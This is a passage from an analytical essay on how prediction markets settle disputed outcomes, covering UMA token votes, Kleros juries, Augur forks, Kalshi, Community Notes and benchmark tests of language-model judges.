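The clearest case of a false verdict is still the contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April 2025. When someone proposed Yes in late March, the two governments had been negotiating for weeks but had not announced an agreement. Liu and colleagues conclude that the correct verdict at that point was "too early".

A trader known as 50-Pence admitted to DL News that he had proposed Yes. He argued that the US Treasury Secretary had said on television, "we have a deal tomorrow", and that the deal's later collapse did not undo the announcement. An announcement could satisfy the criteria, but only with official information from both governments that the two countries had agreed. The Treasury Secretary's statement did not meet the criteria because it was one side's prediction of a deal the next day.

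A pseudonymous investigator cited by DL News said the proposer's wallet had been used to bet $200,000 on Yes. If so, the standard $750 bond was less than 0.5% of the bet. A person with direct knowledge of the matter told DL News that the proposer deliberately chose a weekend, when fewer people were watching. After another trader challenged the answer, people allegedly filled the contract's Discord thread with messages urging token holders to vote Yes. 50-Pence denied cheating.

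Token holders then approved Yes. A single wallet cast about 25% of the votes, according to Yellow. A news report headlined *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* blamed the owner of the wallet BornTooLate.Eth, who had become one of the largest holders of UMA tokens. In this account, an attacker bought enough tokens to force through a false answer.

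Other traders believed that the large holders who vote in most disputes had decided the question, and that no attacker had taken over the vote. An answer needs 65% of the staked tokens, so a wallet with 25% needed others with at least another 40%, which partly supports their view. The alleged attacker, BornTooLate.Eth, was also the largest No voter more than a year later in the dispute over Strategy's bitcoin sale. Someone who had bought tokens for a single attack would probably have sold them by then.

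Rahman and colleagues suggest how honest voters could have supported the false answer. If large holders visibly back a wrong answer early, others may fear losing tokens by voting for the truth. DL News saw a screenshot in which a UMA token holder admitted voting against their own view in another dispute.

Most likely, a proposer with a stake in the outcome and a few large wallets made Yes look like the probable winner, and other voters followed. It could also have been an organized attack, because one person could have controlled several of the other wallets. No public evidence shows that 50-Pence and the owner of BornTooLate.Eth worked together.

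Cointelegraph's *Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet* reports that Polymarket called the case an "unprecedented situation" and promised new monitoring systems. But it refused to issue refunds, telling users that this had not been a market failure. That is true only in the sense that the contract paid out according to the vote, as designed. Polymarket's terms of use also disclaim responsibility for disputes over how contracts resolve. Polymarket could still have issued refunds, since Devor describes another case in which it paid traders back because it believed UMA had reached the wrong answer.

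### A ceasefire and a phone call

In April 2026, Garrick Wilhelm, a trader from British Columbia, bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not reach a ceasefire. Israel then agreed to a truce with the Lebanese government. Some traders argued that this counted as a deal with Hezbollah, the armed group Israel had been fighting in Lebanon. UMA's voters agreed, with 87% in favor, and Wilhelm lost the bet.

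Everyone knew that Israel and Lebanon had agreed to a truce, but they disagreed about whether the Lebanese government's agreement counted as agreement by Hezbollah, an armed group within its borders. Wilhelm's reading is more literal, because the question named Hezbollah. The other side could say that most people took "a ceasefire with Hezbollah" to mean a truce covering Lebanon. The size of the majority does not show which reading is better.

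A contract from March 2026 shows how voters can change their minds when someone powerful speaks up. It asked whether President Trump would talk to China's president, Xi Jinping, that month, and about $12 million of bets depended on it. Trump told reporters that the two had spoken, but Chinese state media, which often report such calls, never confirmed it. Devor describes what happened next:

1. On 29 March, a voter with roughly 10% of the vote announced support for Yes on Discord. The market's odds of Yes climbed as high as 96.5%, although there was no fresh news.
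2. Polymarket then posted a note saying that there was no consensus of credible reporting that the call had happened.
3. Dozens of voters switched sides, the odds reversed, and the contract resolved to No.

Two voters who had bet on No also voted No, but they probably influenced the result much less than Polymarket did. Its note reversed the expected result without new evidence about the call. This fits the complaint from traders in the Strategy dispute that voters treat such notes as binding. *Polymarket Isn’t a Prediction Market for the Real World*, by reticulating, describes a similar sequence in May 2026, when Polymarket updated a question's rules after voters had leaned heavily toward Yes.

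### The case for the voters

Polymarket told Barron's that the risk of losing staked tokens deters people from voting against a verifiable outcome, whatever they have bet. But the penalty is too small to deter someone with a large bet. Lambur's claim that votes by people with bets on the outcome did not change the results is more convincing, at least for lopsided votes.

A former member of the UMA.rocks committee, known as Scout, defended voting on questions he had bet on. UMA.rocks had removed him after allegations of market manipulation, which he denied. He told the Journal that the choice was between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest". He argued that voters without a bet spend five minutes at most on research, while those with money at stake have a reason to find the right answer.

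Scout is right that traders often know a question best. They may have followed a negotiation for weeks and read every word of the rules. But a bet gives them a reason to look for evidence that helps their side, and they have no reason to publish any contrary evidence they find. Traders would make good advocates, but someone else could decide the case. Platforms could also pay people without bets to spend more than five minutes on a case, which would be cheap by Liu and colleagues' estimates.

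Most verdicts are probably uncontroversial, since so many of them only reject a premature answer. The large majorities are consistent with this but don't prove it, because voters also gain by siding with the expected winner.

The public record does not prove that people have rigged votes. DL News found that prominent members of a private trading channel rarely lost money on disputed contracts, but it could not confirm that they coordinated, and two accused traders denied it. Traders might also win disputes more often because they read the rules carefully. DL News saw chat logs in which a UMA token holder said that prominent bettors frequently asked for votes that matched their bets. Lambur said his team did not know of anyone contacting token holders directly. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation,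 which is easier to show than manipulation of a particular vote.

### Reforms

UMA's main reform so far limits who may propose answers. In August 2025, it restricted Polymarket proposals to 37 approved addresses, according to Yellow. This might have stopped the proposal in the Ukraine case, but it left the voters and their voting power unchanged. The number of disputes has also continued to grow. Devor counted 354 Polymarket votes in March 2026, more than triple the number a year earlier. The number of contracts grew quickly too, so these totals can't show whether approved proposers make fewer mistakes.

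Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, called the dispute process "messy" at a Harvard Business School event in March 2026 and promised improvements without giving details. Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, had also promised to reform its governance, but BitcoinWorld, citing Bloomberg, reports that those plans are on indefinite hold. UMA's managed oracle still uses the token vote for disputes. *Whether Is Not When*, published in October 2026, still describes UMA's token holders as the ones who decide.

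Polymarket still uses UMA on its international platform, where most of the trading takes place, but not on its newer platform for US customers. The investor Nic Carter argues that Polymarket should decide disputes itself instead of leaving them to anonymous token holders. Liu and colleagues would keep the vote and add a trusted reviewer. Rahman and colleagues favor secret ballots, votes by a subset of participants who might have relevant expertise, and larger panels on appeal.

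A ban on voting in disputes one has bet on would be hard to enforce. UMA could exclude a wallet with a visible position, but its owner could place the next bet from an unconnected wallet. The ban might also make conflicts of interest harder to study, because voters with bets would have a reason to hide them. Choosing voters at random for each dispute could make attacks harder to prepare, but if UMA weighted the draw by tokens, large holders would still be chosen often.

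### An audit of the verdicts

Voting records show which wallets voted, how much weight each had and, in some cases, what their owners had bet. They don't show whether the verdict was true, because voters with large bets may still choose the right answer and many disinterested voters may misread a rule.

Independent experts could measure the error rate by judging a random sample of disputes without knowing how UMA had ruled:

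1. **Draw the sample.** List every dispute decided in a given period and choose cases at random. Sample "too early" verdicts separately, because they are numerous and often easy. Include extra high-value cases, then adjust the totals so that these don't count too heavily.
2. **Prepare the files.** Give the experts the original rules, any later notes with their dates, and the evidence that was available when people voted. Remove the votes, market prices and Discord arguments.
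3. **Judge each case twice.** Two experts with no bets or UMA tokens work separately. They can answer Yes, No, too early or undecidable, first under the original rules and then with the later notes added. If they disagree, a third expert judges the case.
4. **Add later evidence.** The experts then see what became public after the vote. A verdict may have been reasonable at the time but still false.
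5. **Compare the answers with UMA's.** Report the error rate for cases with a clear answer, and separately report how many cases the experts found ambiguous.

The experts should say whether they already knew a case's outcome, since some would remember the famous ones. If the experts often disagreed with one another, the problem would lie more with the questions than with UMA's voters. Comparing the two answers in step 3 would also show how often Polymarket's notes had changed the correct verdict.

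If an audit of 300 clear cases found an error rate of 5%, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points. If each expert spent an hour on a case and charged $100, the first two opinions on every case would cost $60,000. That is small compared with the roughly $5 billion at stake in a year of disputes, according to Market Briefs' *Nine Anonymous Wallets Now Decide $5 Billion In Polymarket Bets* (2026).

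Researchers would need a larger sample to find out whether conflicts of interest make verdicts worse. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 10%, they would need about 435 cases with interested voters and 435 without. The Journal identified a little over 300 disputes with interested voters in a year, so collecting enough cases would take about a year and a half. Researchers would also have to compare disputes of similar size and difficulty, because voters probably both bet more and make more mistakes on large, ambiguous questions.

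## Other ways to choose who decides

In a token vote, whoever holds the most tokens decides, even if they have bet on the answer. Other systems leave the decision to a small random jury, whoever will risk the most money, a company, or volunteers who usually disagree with one another. Some schemes pay people for their reports without anyone ruling on the question.

| Method | Who decides | Main cost | Speed | Typical failure |
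|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury drawn by lot | A few token holders | Fees for each juror | One vote, plus another for each appeal | Jurors guess what other jurors will say |
| Rising bonds, with a fork as last resort | Whoever posts the last bond, or all token holders | Locked-up money, and a frozen platform during a fork | In Augur, a week per dispute and up to 60 days for a fork | Nobody pays to defend the right answer |
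| Named operator | A company's staff | Staff time on every question | Can be immediate | One mistaken or biased company has the last word |
| Agreement across opposed groups | Volunteer raters | Volunteers' time | Often too slow to matter | No answer on divisive questions |
| Payment without a ruling | The last forecaster, in effect | Payments to many informed people | As soon as reporting ends | Everyone relies on the same false source |

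### Juries drawn by lot

Kleros is a service on the Ethereum blockchain that settles disputes with small juries. *Accord* (2026), which proposes a rival system, describes how Kleros works. People stake tokens in one of several subcourts, and each dispute is filed with a subcourt. A program draws jurors at random, and a person with twice the stake is twice as likely to be drawn. The jurors vote in secret and then reveal their votes, and the answer with the most votes wins. Jurors who chose it receive fees and the stakes of those who didn't. Each appeal goes to a new panel with twice as many jurors plus one, so a panel of 3 is followed by panels of 7, 15 and 31.

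Suppose someone holds a share s of the stake and all the other jurors vote honestly. If each seat is a separate draw, the chance that this person gets a majority on a panel of n is the sum of

C(n, j) × s^j × (1 − s)^(n − j)

over every j greater than n/2, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j seats out of n.

| Panel | Seats needed | Chance with 30% of the stake | Chance with 60% of the stake |
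|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 22% | 65% |
| 7 | 4 | 13% | 71% |
| 15 | 8 | 5% | 79% |
| 31 | 16 | 1% | 87% |

Appeals protect against an attacker who holds a minority of a subcourt's stake, but they help one who holds a majority. An attacker might need only a small fraction of all tokens to gain a majority in a subcourt where little is staked. Kleros's last defense against a majority attack is a fork.

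The same table also applies to honest mistakes. If each juror independently has a 30% chance of misjudging a case, a panel of 3 is wrong 22% of the time and a panel of 15 is wrong 5% of the time. But if a misleading document gives each juror a 60% chance of error, an appeal to a larger panel makes the wrong verdict more likely.

Jurors get paid for agreeing with the majority because, as *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2022) points out, anonymous jurors who don't care about the result could collect a flat fee and vote at random. Suppose a juror gains $20 for siding with the majority and loses $30 otherwise. If guessing matches the majority half the time and studying the case matches it 90% of the time, studying raises the juror's expected payoff by 0.4 × $50, or $20. If the juror can match the majority 80% of the time after only glancing at the title, studying adds just $5.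 Jurors will therefore give the least attention to cases that look easy, including those that aren't.

*Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* also reports that Kleros had "allegedly" settled more than a thousand disputes by early 2022. *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) lists the main kinds of dispute as curated lists, escrow, insurance and token listings. Aragon Court, which worked in the same way, had settled fewer than 50. These counts don't measure how often the juries are right. In 2020, *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* noted that nobody had measured Kleros's error rate, so the claim that jurors converge on the truth was a conjecture. An audit like the one outlined above for UMA would test it.

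A jury takes less work than UMA's vote because most token holders can ignore most cases. It also gives bribers less time, since they don't know whom to approach until the jurors are drawn. But after the draw, they need to bribe only two people on the first panel.

### Bonds that keep rising

On Reality.eth, another Ethereum service, anyone can answer a question by posting a bond, and anyone can replace that answer by posting at least twice as much. If nobody does so within a set time, the last answer stands. A dispute that starts at $10 passes $10,000 after ten replacements and $10 million after twenty. Someone defending a false answer has to keep doubling the money at risk, while each honest opponent stands to win the defender's bonds, so most people give up early. If they don't, the question can go to an arbitrator chosen in advance, so Liu and colleagues class Reality.eth as crowdsourced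 answers with review by an operator.

Augur, one of the oldest blockchain prediction markets, has no such arbitrator. Peterson, Krug and colleagues (2015), in *Augur*, describe a system in which a reporter chosen by the market's creator has three days to give an answer. Holders of Augur's token, REP, then have a week to dispute it. If A is the total staked on all answers so far and S the amount already staked on the answer a disputer prefers, the disputer needs a bond of

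B = 2A − 3S.

Several people can fund one bond together. If the first report is Yes with 1 REP behind it, a long dispute goes like this:

| Dispute | New answer | Bond | Total on Yes | Total on No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | No | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Yes | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | No | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | Yes | 12 | 16 | 8 |

After every successful dispute, the leading answer has exactly two-thirds of the stake. The winners split the other third, so they earn 50% on their stake. Someone with no bet on the market therefore has a financial reason to join a dispute only if they are at least two-thirds sure of winning, the same threshold as for a UMA challenger.

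A dishonest market creator can exploit this procedure. In an example from Peterson and colleagues, a creator named Serena makes her own website the source of record. She reports outcome A while the site shows B. After honest users dispute her report, she changes the site to A. Some honest people lose their bonds whichever answer wins.

BreakerMag's *Core Developer Says Augur’s Working on a Fix for Invalid Market Scam* describes another early abuse, in which someone created deliberately confusing markets and attracted bets before pointing out the flaw. An invalid market pays the same for every outcome, so in a market with two outcomes, someone could buy the unlikely one for 5 cents and receive 50. Augur had a deposit meant to discourage invalid markets, but a bug prevented it from stopping the scheme.

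### Letting users choose a version of the truth

If a bond in an Augur dispute exceeds 2.5% of all REP, Augur's token, the system forks. It creates a separate copy of itself, called a universe, for each possible answer. Token holders have up to 60 days to move their tokens into one of these universes, and they can't move them back. The universe that receives the most tokens determines the verdict, and the other unsettled markets continue there.

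Traders should abandon any universe in which the oracle has given a false answer, as with the split that Buterin proposed in 2015. That universe's tokens would then become worthless, even if it had attracted more tokens than any other. UMA's traders cannot escape a corrupt majority this way.

Peterson and colleagues work out when an attack would fail. If more than half of all tokens move to the true universe, no false one can win. Otherwise, an attacker has to sacrifice at least as many tokens as honest holders move. Let V be the value of all REP, S the share that moves to the true universe, and I the money at stake in Augur's markets. Allowing for bets elsewhere worth half as much again, the attack is unprofitable if

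S × V > 1.5 × I.

They assume that S is at least 20%, so REP must be worth at least 7.5 times the money in Augur's markets. Protecting $10 million of bets would require REP worth $75 million. The allowance for bets elsewhere is a guess.

A fork is disruptive even when it works. It can settle only one question, and every other unsettled market has to wait up to 60 days. Exchanges and wallet companies have to handle several new tokens, and holders have to find out what happened and act. Peterson and colleagues called a fork "the nuclear option" and expected the threat of one to be enough in most cases.

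Forks are also poorly suited to honest disagreement. *Forking in effort-intensive Schelling game systems* describes a dispute in an Augur market on which party would control the US House of Representatives after the midterm elections. One side read the rules literally and the other followed their spirit. When the House changes hands, the old majority stays in control until the new members take their seats in January, so the answer can depend on the date used. The dispute ended before it forced a fork. Otherwise, Augur might have split permanently over a badly worded question, with honest people on both sides.

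Augur finally forked in 2026 because a supporter arranged it. Omelchenko reports in *REP Jumps 50% in a Week as Dev Gets Community Support* that by October 2025 the platform had no activity and its old interface no longer loaded properly. Its token, REP, had lost more than 99% of its peak value. The developer Micah Zoltu collected 200,000 REP to fund the disputes and the fork, knowing the contributors would lose their deposits. Zoltu wanted to see the mechanism work and to remove holders who had become inattentive.

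Zoltu expected the disputes to last 12 to 20 weeks, which fits the bond formula. With bonds starting from 1 REP and 11 million REP in existence, the 19th dispute is the first to need a bond above 2.5% of the supply. Under the original design, holders could move their tokens at any time, although tokens moved late wouldn't count toward the verdict. In the version that forked, tokens not moved within two months can no longer be moved.

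The fork was over a question about NASA's Artemis II moon mission, according to The Defiant's *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus To Solve Prediction Markets’ Biggest Unanswered Question*. In August 2026, CoinGecko listed a token called REPV2_YES_1 with a supply of 6.5 million. If these are the tokens that moved to the Yes universe, as the name suggests, nearly 60% of all REP moved there. In that case, an attack would have been impossible by the formula above.

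That turnout is higher than the 20% in the original calculation, and it shows that the software and the migration can work. It is weak evidence that a fork would defeat a real attacker. Holders had months of warning, which an attacker would not give, and the platform had recently had no active markets, whereas an attacker might have bet millions of dollars on the false answer. The Defiant's syndicated article nevertheless describes the fork as a test "under real economic conditions".

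The new token was worth about $5 million in total, so under the 7.5-to-1 rule it could protect only about $670,000 of bets. Augur's backers have proposed a successor, Lituus, which would create and auction replacement tokens after a fork so that an attacker has to buy control twice. The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi* reports their estimate that an attack would cost 134% of the total token value, up from 92%. At the August price, that is still less than $7 million.

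### A company that decides

Kalshi settles its own markets. Its staff can read evidence, interpret an unusual rule and correct an obvious mistake before anyone gets paid, and nobody can overrule them by buying tokens. Liu and colleagues rate this design as able to handle all kinds of questions and resist both honest errors and manipulation, but as labor-intensive because staff have to deal with every market.

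That rating assumes the operator is honest and competent. A traditional bookmaker has a direct reason to refuse a winning bet, since it has to pay the winner. Rahman and colleagues point out that a prediction market doesn't have this conflict, because the losing traders' money pays the winners. But an operator may favor a customer who brings in a lot of fees, or hesitate to admit an error after paying out, and its employees may have bets of their own.

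Legal accountability is the main protection. A regulated exchange can send doubtful outcomes to a review committee, record the committee's reasons and bar its members from trading. Customers who lose money know which company to sue, and a regulator can demand documents, but nobody can easily question the owner of an anonymous UMA wallet. Polymarket's accountability is less clear, because token holders formally made the decisions but Polymarket's notes have swayed their votes.

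The law may not help an individual trader much. Suing over a $500 bet costs more than the bet, and a court may consider only whether the company followed its own rules. The law is also changing. K&L Gates' *2026 Mid-Year Prediction Market Report* (2026) covers ongoing lawsuits over how to classify these contracts and over the roles of state and federal authorities. It also covers joint federal enforcement against insider dealing.

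An operator is also a single point of failure. If one internal team misreads a rule, the error can affect every contract with that wording, and no outsider can correct it before the payout.

Some of this risk disappears if an outside organization with no stake in the market makes the ruling. Rahman and colleagues report that the Associated Press has experimented with recording US election results on Ethereum, and that a market can replace such an arbiter without rebuilding the platform. Outside arbiters work well for subjects with an established authority, like elections, and less well for questions like the meaning of "suit".

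### Agreement between opposed groups

Community Notes, a program on the social network X, lets volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate the notes, and a note appears only if it has support from people who usually disagree with each other, so a simple majority isn't enough.

The core of the system is a formula that predicts how a person will rate a note:

rating = m + u + h + p × q

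Here m is the average rating, u is how generous this person usually is, and h is how helpful the note is to people in general. In the last part, which covers shared viewpoints, p is the person's position on a scale and q is the note's slant on the same scale. The program finds the values that best reproduce the existing ratings, without any labels for who is left-wing or right-wing, and people who rate alike end up with similar positions. Researchers call h the note intercept, and *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) uses it to measure a note's helpfulness. A note normally needs an h of about 0.4 to appear.

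In a simplified case, "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, the average is 0.5, and each rater's position is either +1 or −1.

| Ratings | Helpfulness h | Slant q | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides say helpful | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| The +1 side says helpful, the −1 side says not helpful | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| Only the +1 side rates the note, and says helpful | About 0.08 | About 0.42 | No |

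In the last row, the ratings show only that h + q = 0.5, so either helpfulness or slant could explain them. The program penalizes large values, and it penalizes a large h five times as heavily as a large q, so it attributes most of the support to slant. A thousand more ratings from the same side would have little effect on that result.

Published notes seem to be accurate. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. Other studies it cites found that notes often cite good sources and usually agree with professional fact-checkers. There is a large body of medical evidence on vaccines, so the 98% figure may not hold for notes on a disputed airstrike.

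Speed and coverage are much worse. Of the posts with at least one proposed note, 91% never show a note, and notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had happened. If both figures applied to the same posts and all posts got equal attention, only about 2% of the engagement (0.09 × 0.2) would happen while a note was visible. Accurate notes on divisive subjects can fail to appear simply because one side won't rate them helpful.

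X has allowed outside developers to run AI note writers since July 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that these writers supported 86% growth in the number of notes shown. Most of their successful notes were on posts for which no human had proposed one. Human-written notes still do well on topics that move fast or need nuance.

People still rate every note, which now limits the program's growth. A language model can write thousands of notes an hour, but each note needs ratings from volunteers on both sides. They judge whether a note is helpful, and a well-written false note might fool both groups.

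A market would have trouble using this method for final verdicts. Traders lose money if they accept a fact that goes against their side of a contract, whereas political opponents can sometimes accept an inconvenient fact and lose little. A group could also block a verdict by rating every answer unhelpful. The method is more useful for selecting evidence to show a judge and for building AI training sets from claims on which opposed raters agree, though such sets would leave out most of the divisive claims.

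### Paying for reports that nobody can check

Some questions, such as whether a policy caused a fall in crime, may never get a reliable answer. Researchers have designed ways to reward honest reports on such questions by comparing people's reports with one another.

In Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, each person gives an answer and predicts how other people will answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 40% of respondents answer Yes and 60% answer No, but the average predictions (geometric means) were 25% and 75%. A Yes scores log(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47, while a No scores log(0.60/0.75), or about −0.22, even though most people said No. A separate score rewards accurate predictions. The method assumes that people treat their own view as evidence that others hold it too, and so expect it to be more common than everyone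 else does. Each person should therefore expect their honest answer to be the one that is more common than predicted.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that needs no verdict. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own probability. After each forecast, the market ends with a fixed probability. The last forecast, r, then takes the place of the outcome. Someone who moved the forecast from a to b receives

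r × log(b/a) + (1 − r) × log((1 − b)/(1 − a)).

The last few people receive a flat fee instead, since too little information arrives after them to check their reports.

For example, suppose each person has a separate clue that is right 70% of the time. The market starts at 50%, and the first person's clue points to Yes, so an honest forecast is 70%. If later clues bring the last forecast close to the truth, it will be near 100% with probability 0.7 and near 0% with probability 0.3. On average, the first person then earns about 0.08 by forecasting 70% and loses about 0.07 by exaggerating to 90%.

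Paying two people just for agreeing doesn't work as well. If the second person sees the first one's forecast, the first can gain by exaggerating, because two confident forecasts that roughly match pay more than two uncertain ones that match exactly. If the second person can't see it, the first does better by staying close to what everyone believed at the start. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that both incentives to misreport disappear once the last forecaster has enough independent information. With clues that are right 70% of the time, their formula guarantees honesty if 14 more clues arrive after a person's report.

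The proof needs several assumptions:

- Everyone is rational, cares only about expected payment, and starts from the same beliefs about how the clues work.
- Different clues lead to different forecasts, so later people can work out what earlier ones saw.
- Every clue carries some information, and none is conclusive.
- Once the truth is given, one person's clue says nothing about another's.

The last assumption fails when reporters share a source. Suppose the true answer is No, but 15 people have read versions of one false article and each treats it as a separate clue for Yes. Each report multiplies the odds of Yes by 7/3, so the market ends at about 330,000 to 1 in favor of Yes. The first person to report earns 0.34 for moving the market toward the wrong answer.

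Suppose the first person had instead traced the article to its source, found that it was false, and forecast 10%. The other 14 would still push the market above 99.9%, and under the payment rule the first person would lose 1.61 despite being the only one who did any research.

There is little practical evidence for these designs. Srinivasan and colleagues describe tests of related methods as limited, with mixed results, and Rahman and colleagues report no uptake among working prediction markets. The schemes are complicated, and one person can pose as many participants. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which researchers settled at its final prices because the replications took too long. Its forecasts were right 75% of the time. But the traders had expected to be paid on the real results, so their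 accuracy doesn't show that people would be honest if they knew the market would settle at its own final prices.

A simpler rule closes a market once a share has traded above 99 cents for a set time. Rahman and colleagues warn that traders could hold the price up by trading with themselves, or sell a few shares cheaply to keep the market open. They consider the rule too fragile to use alone but suitable for producing a first answer that people can challenge.

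### Which method suits which question

| Type of question | Suitable method | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A published result, such as an election winner | A named operator or outside authority | A way to correct mistakes before payment |
| Many small disputes that need some reading, such as whether a seller delivered an order | A jury drawn by lot | Fees that cover the reading, and enough stake in the subcourt |
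| A clear fact that anyone can check, where few people bother to lie | Rising bonds | Someone watching with money to post, and an arbitrator for the rest |
| A clear fact worth a fortune to an attacker | An accountable operator, with a fork as a last resort if the system has a token | A token worth far more than the bets, and holders who will act |
| The meaning of a word, such as "suit" | A panel without bets that gives written reasons | Permission to answer "undecidable" |
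| A misleading political claim on social media | Agreement across opposed groups | Raters from both sides, and time |
| A question that nobody can ever check, such as the effect of a policy | Truth serum or a self-resolving market, used as an opinion and not as a label | Many people with separate evidence |
| An event known only from one report | None of these until more evidence arrives | A second source with its own access to the facts |

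## Using language models as judges

Juries, token votes and company staff depend on people, who are slow and expensive and may have bet on the outcome. A language-model judge instead reads a question's resolution criteria and the evidence, then gives the verdict. In published tests, such judges have scored from below 80% to about 96%, but the tests used different questions and answer keys.

### From question to verdict

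A complete system has six steps:

1. Give the model the criteria, the deadline and any later clarifications, all with dates. Vass, Ward and Zintus-art (2025), in *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, found that accuracy improved when they first rewrote each question with explicit dates.
2. Collect evidence and record when each source appeared. Kota gave every model the same file of up to ten sources, none published more than a day after the market's resolution date.
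3. Ask for a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1, and reasons that cite the sources. "Too early" and "undecidable" should be possible answers.
4. Get several verdicts separately. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, ran three agents built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. If the three disagreed, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 broke the tie.
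5. Accept the verdict if the models agree and are confident. Otherwise, send the question to a person.
6. Save the prompt, the evidence and the answers so that someone else can check them.

UMA has run an experimental judge, the Optimistic Truth Bot, alongside its human proposers since March 2025. *Inside UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot* (UMA, 2025) describes the design. One component sorts the questions. For prices and sports results, the bot runs a short program that fetches the answer from an exchange or a sports-data company. For everything else, it searches the web with Perplexity. Another component, the overseer, checks the answer and can send it back with a hint about what went wrong. After four failed rounds, the bot marks the question "too early", waits five minutes and tries again.

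The overseer also rejects an answer if Polymarket's price implies at least an 85% chance of the opposite. This can catch a faulty data feed, but it makes the verdict depend partly on what traders expect the verdict to be. After Polymarket published its note on Strategy's bitcoin sale, Yes shares traded below one cent, so the overseer would have rejected Yes, the true answer.

### Accuracy in tests

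| Test | Models | Questions | Answer key | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vass and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1,660 Polymarket outcomes | Polymarket's verdicts | 89.3% |
| UMA | Perplexity and other tools | Over 3,000 Polymarket markets | Polymarket's verdicts | About 78% |
| Wen and colleagues | Five models, tested separately | 259 disputed Polymarket markets | Polymarket's verdicts | 71.4% to 89.6% |
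| Kota | Three small or older models, voting | 1,189 Kalshi questions | Kalshi's rulings | 83.4% |
| Bosse and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 computer-generated questions | An expert's answers | 96% |

Vass and colleagues did their study at Chainlink, an oracle company that, like UMA, was testing its own system. They used only markets with more than $100,000 in trading, which tend to get plenty of news coverage. Kota points out that they also didn't exclude events that GPT-4o might have learned about in training. The Chainlink system was right on 99.7% of sports questions but only 85.0% of cryptocurrency questions and 84.3% of political ones. It had trouble counting and ordering events, such as determining whether Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March.

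In *UMA's AI Experiment*, UMA (2025) reports that the bot was 78% accurate overall and 95% accurate on markets that resolved Yes or No. The higher figure excludes the premature proposals that cause most UMA disputes. The bot scored 99.3% on sports and asset prices. On questions about how often someone would say a word or phrase, such as "steel mill" at a Trump rally, it scored 72% even with premature proposals excluded.

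UMA compares these results with a human record of 98.2%, which is the share of proposals that nobody challenged. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this figure the accuracy of human answers, but it counts a wrong answer that nobody noticed as a success and a correct answer that someone wrongly challenged as a failure.

Bosse and colleagues provide the best evidence, although they too were testing their own company's system. An expert independently resolved a random 100 of their 1,499 questions, averaging 13 minutes each, and disagreed with the system on four. The system wrongly answered Yes once and No once, and it answered two questions that it should have discarded because their sources had no data. The 95% interval for the error rate is 1.6% to 9.8%.

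These questions were easier to settle than most. The system had generated 14,073 questions and kept only those that passed its checks, including a check that another agent could almost certainly resolve them. A program that always answered No would have scored about 71%, because that share of the final set resolved No.

The newest models tested, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, date from late 2025, so none of these tests covers the models of late 2026. Current models probably make fewer mistakes, but the tests can't show whether different models still make the same mistakes as each other.

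### Matching the token voters

Wen and colleagues tried to predict disputes from the rules, and also tested whether models could settle disputes that had already begun. Five models with web access answered each of the 259 questions three times, and each model's majority answer counted.

| Model | Matched the final verdict | Gave the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
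| Qwen-Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

The top three models are only four questions apart, so their order means little.

A model can match UMA's verdict and still be wrong. A model that answered Yes on the Ukraine mineral contract, for example, would have gained a point for matching a false verdict. If 5% of the 259 verdicts were wrong and every question had two possible answers, a model that matched 89.6% of the verdicts could be right on anywhere from 84.6% of the questions (if it matched every wrong verdict) to 94.6% (if it matched none of them).

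Many of the cases may also have been easy. In the sequence that Wen and colleagues call typical, nobody challenges the second proposal, so there is no deciding vote. The first proposal may have been premature, and everyone may have known the result by the time of the second.

The models may also have found the verdicts online. The researchers relied on the prompt alone to restrict them to information from before UMA's decision. All the markets had already resolved, so a search for a market's question could return that market's page or an article about the dispute. Filtering pages by publication date, as Kota did, is safer but can still fail, because publishers update old pages without changing the date.

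A stricter test would give the models only pages saved before the decision. Researchers could also run the models on live disputes and publish a hash of each answer before voting ends. UMA's bot comes close to this, since it posts its answers publicly while people can still challenge the proposal.

### Three models with the same mistakes

Kota tested whether DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and an OpenAI model (GPT-5 Nano in the paper's text, GPT-4o in its tables) do better together than alone. Individually, they scored between 81.2% and 82.4%. A majority vote scored 82.9%, and weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence raised that to 83.4%. The weighting changed the result on only eight questions, seven of them for the better.

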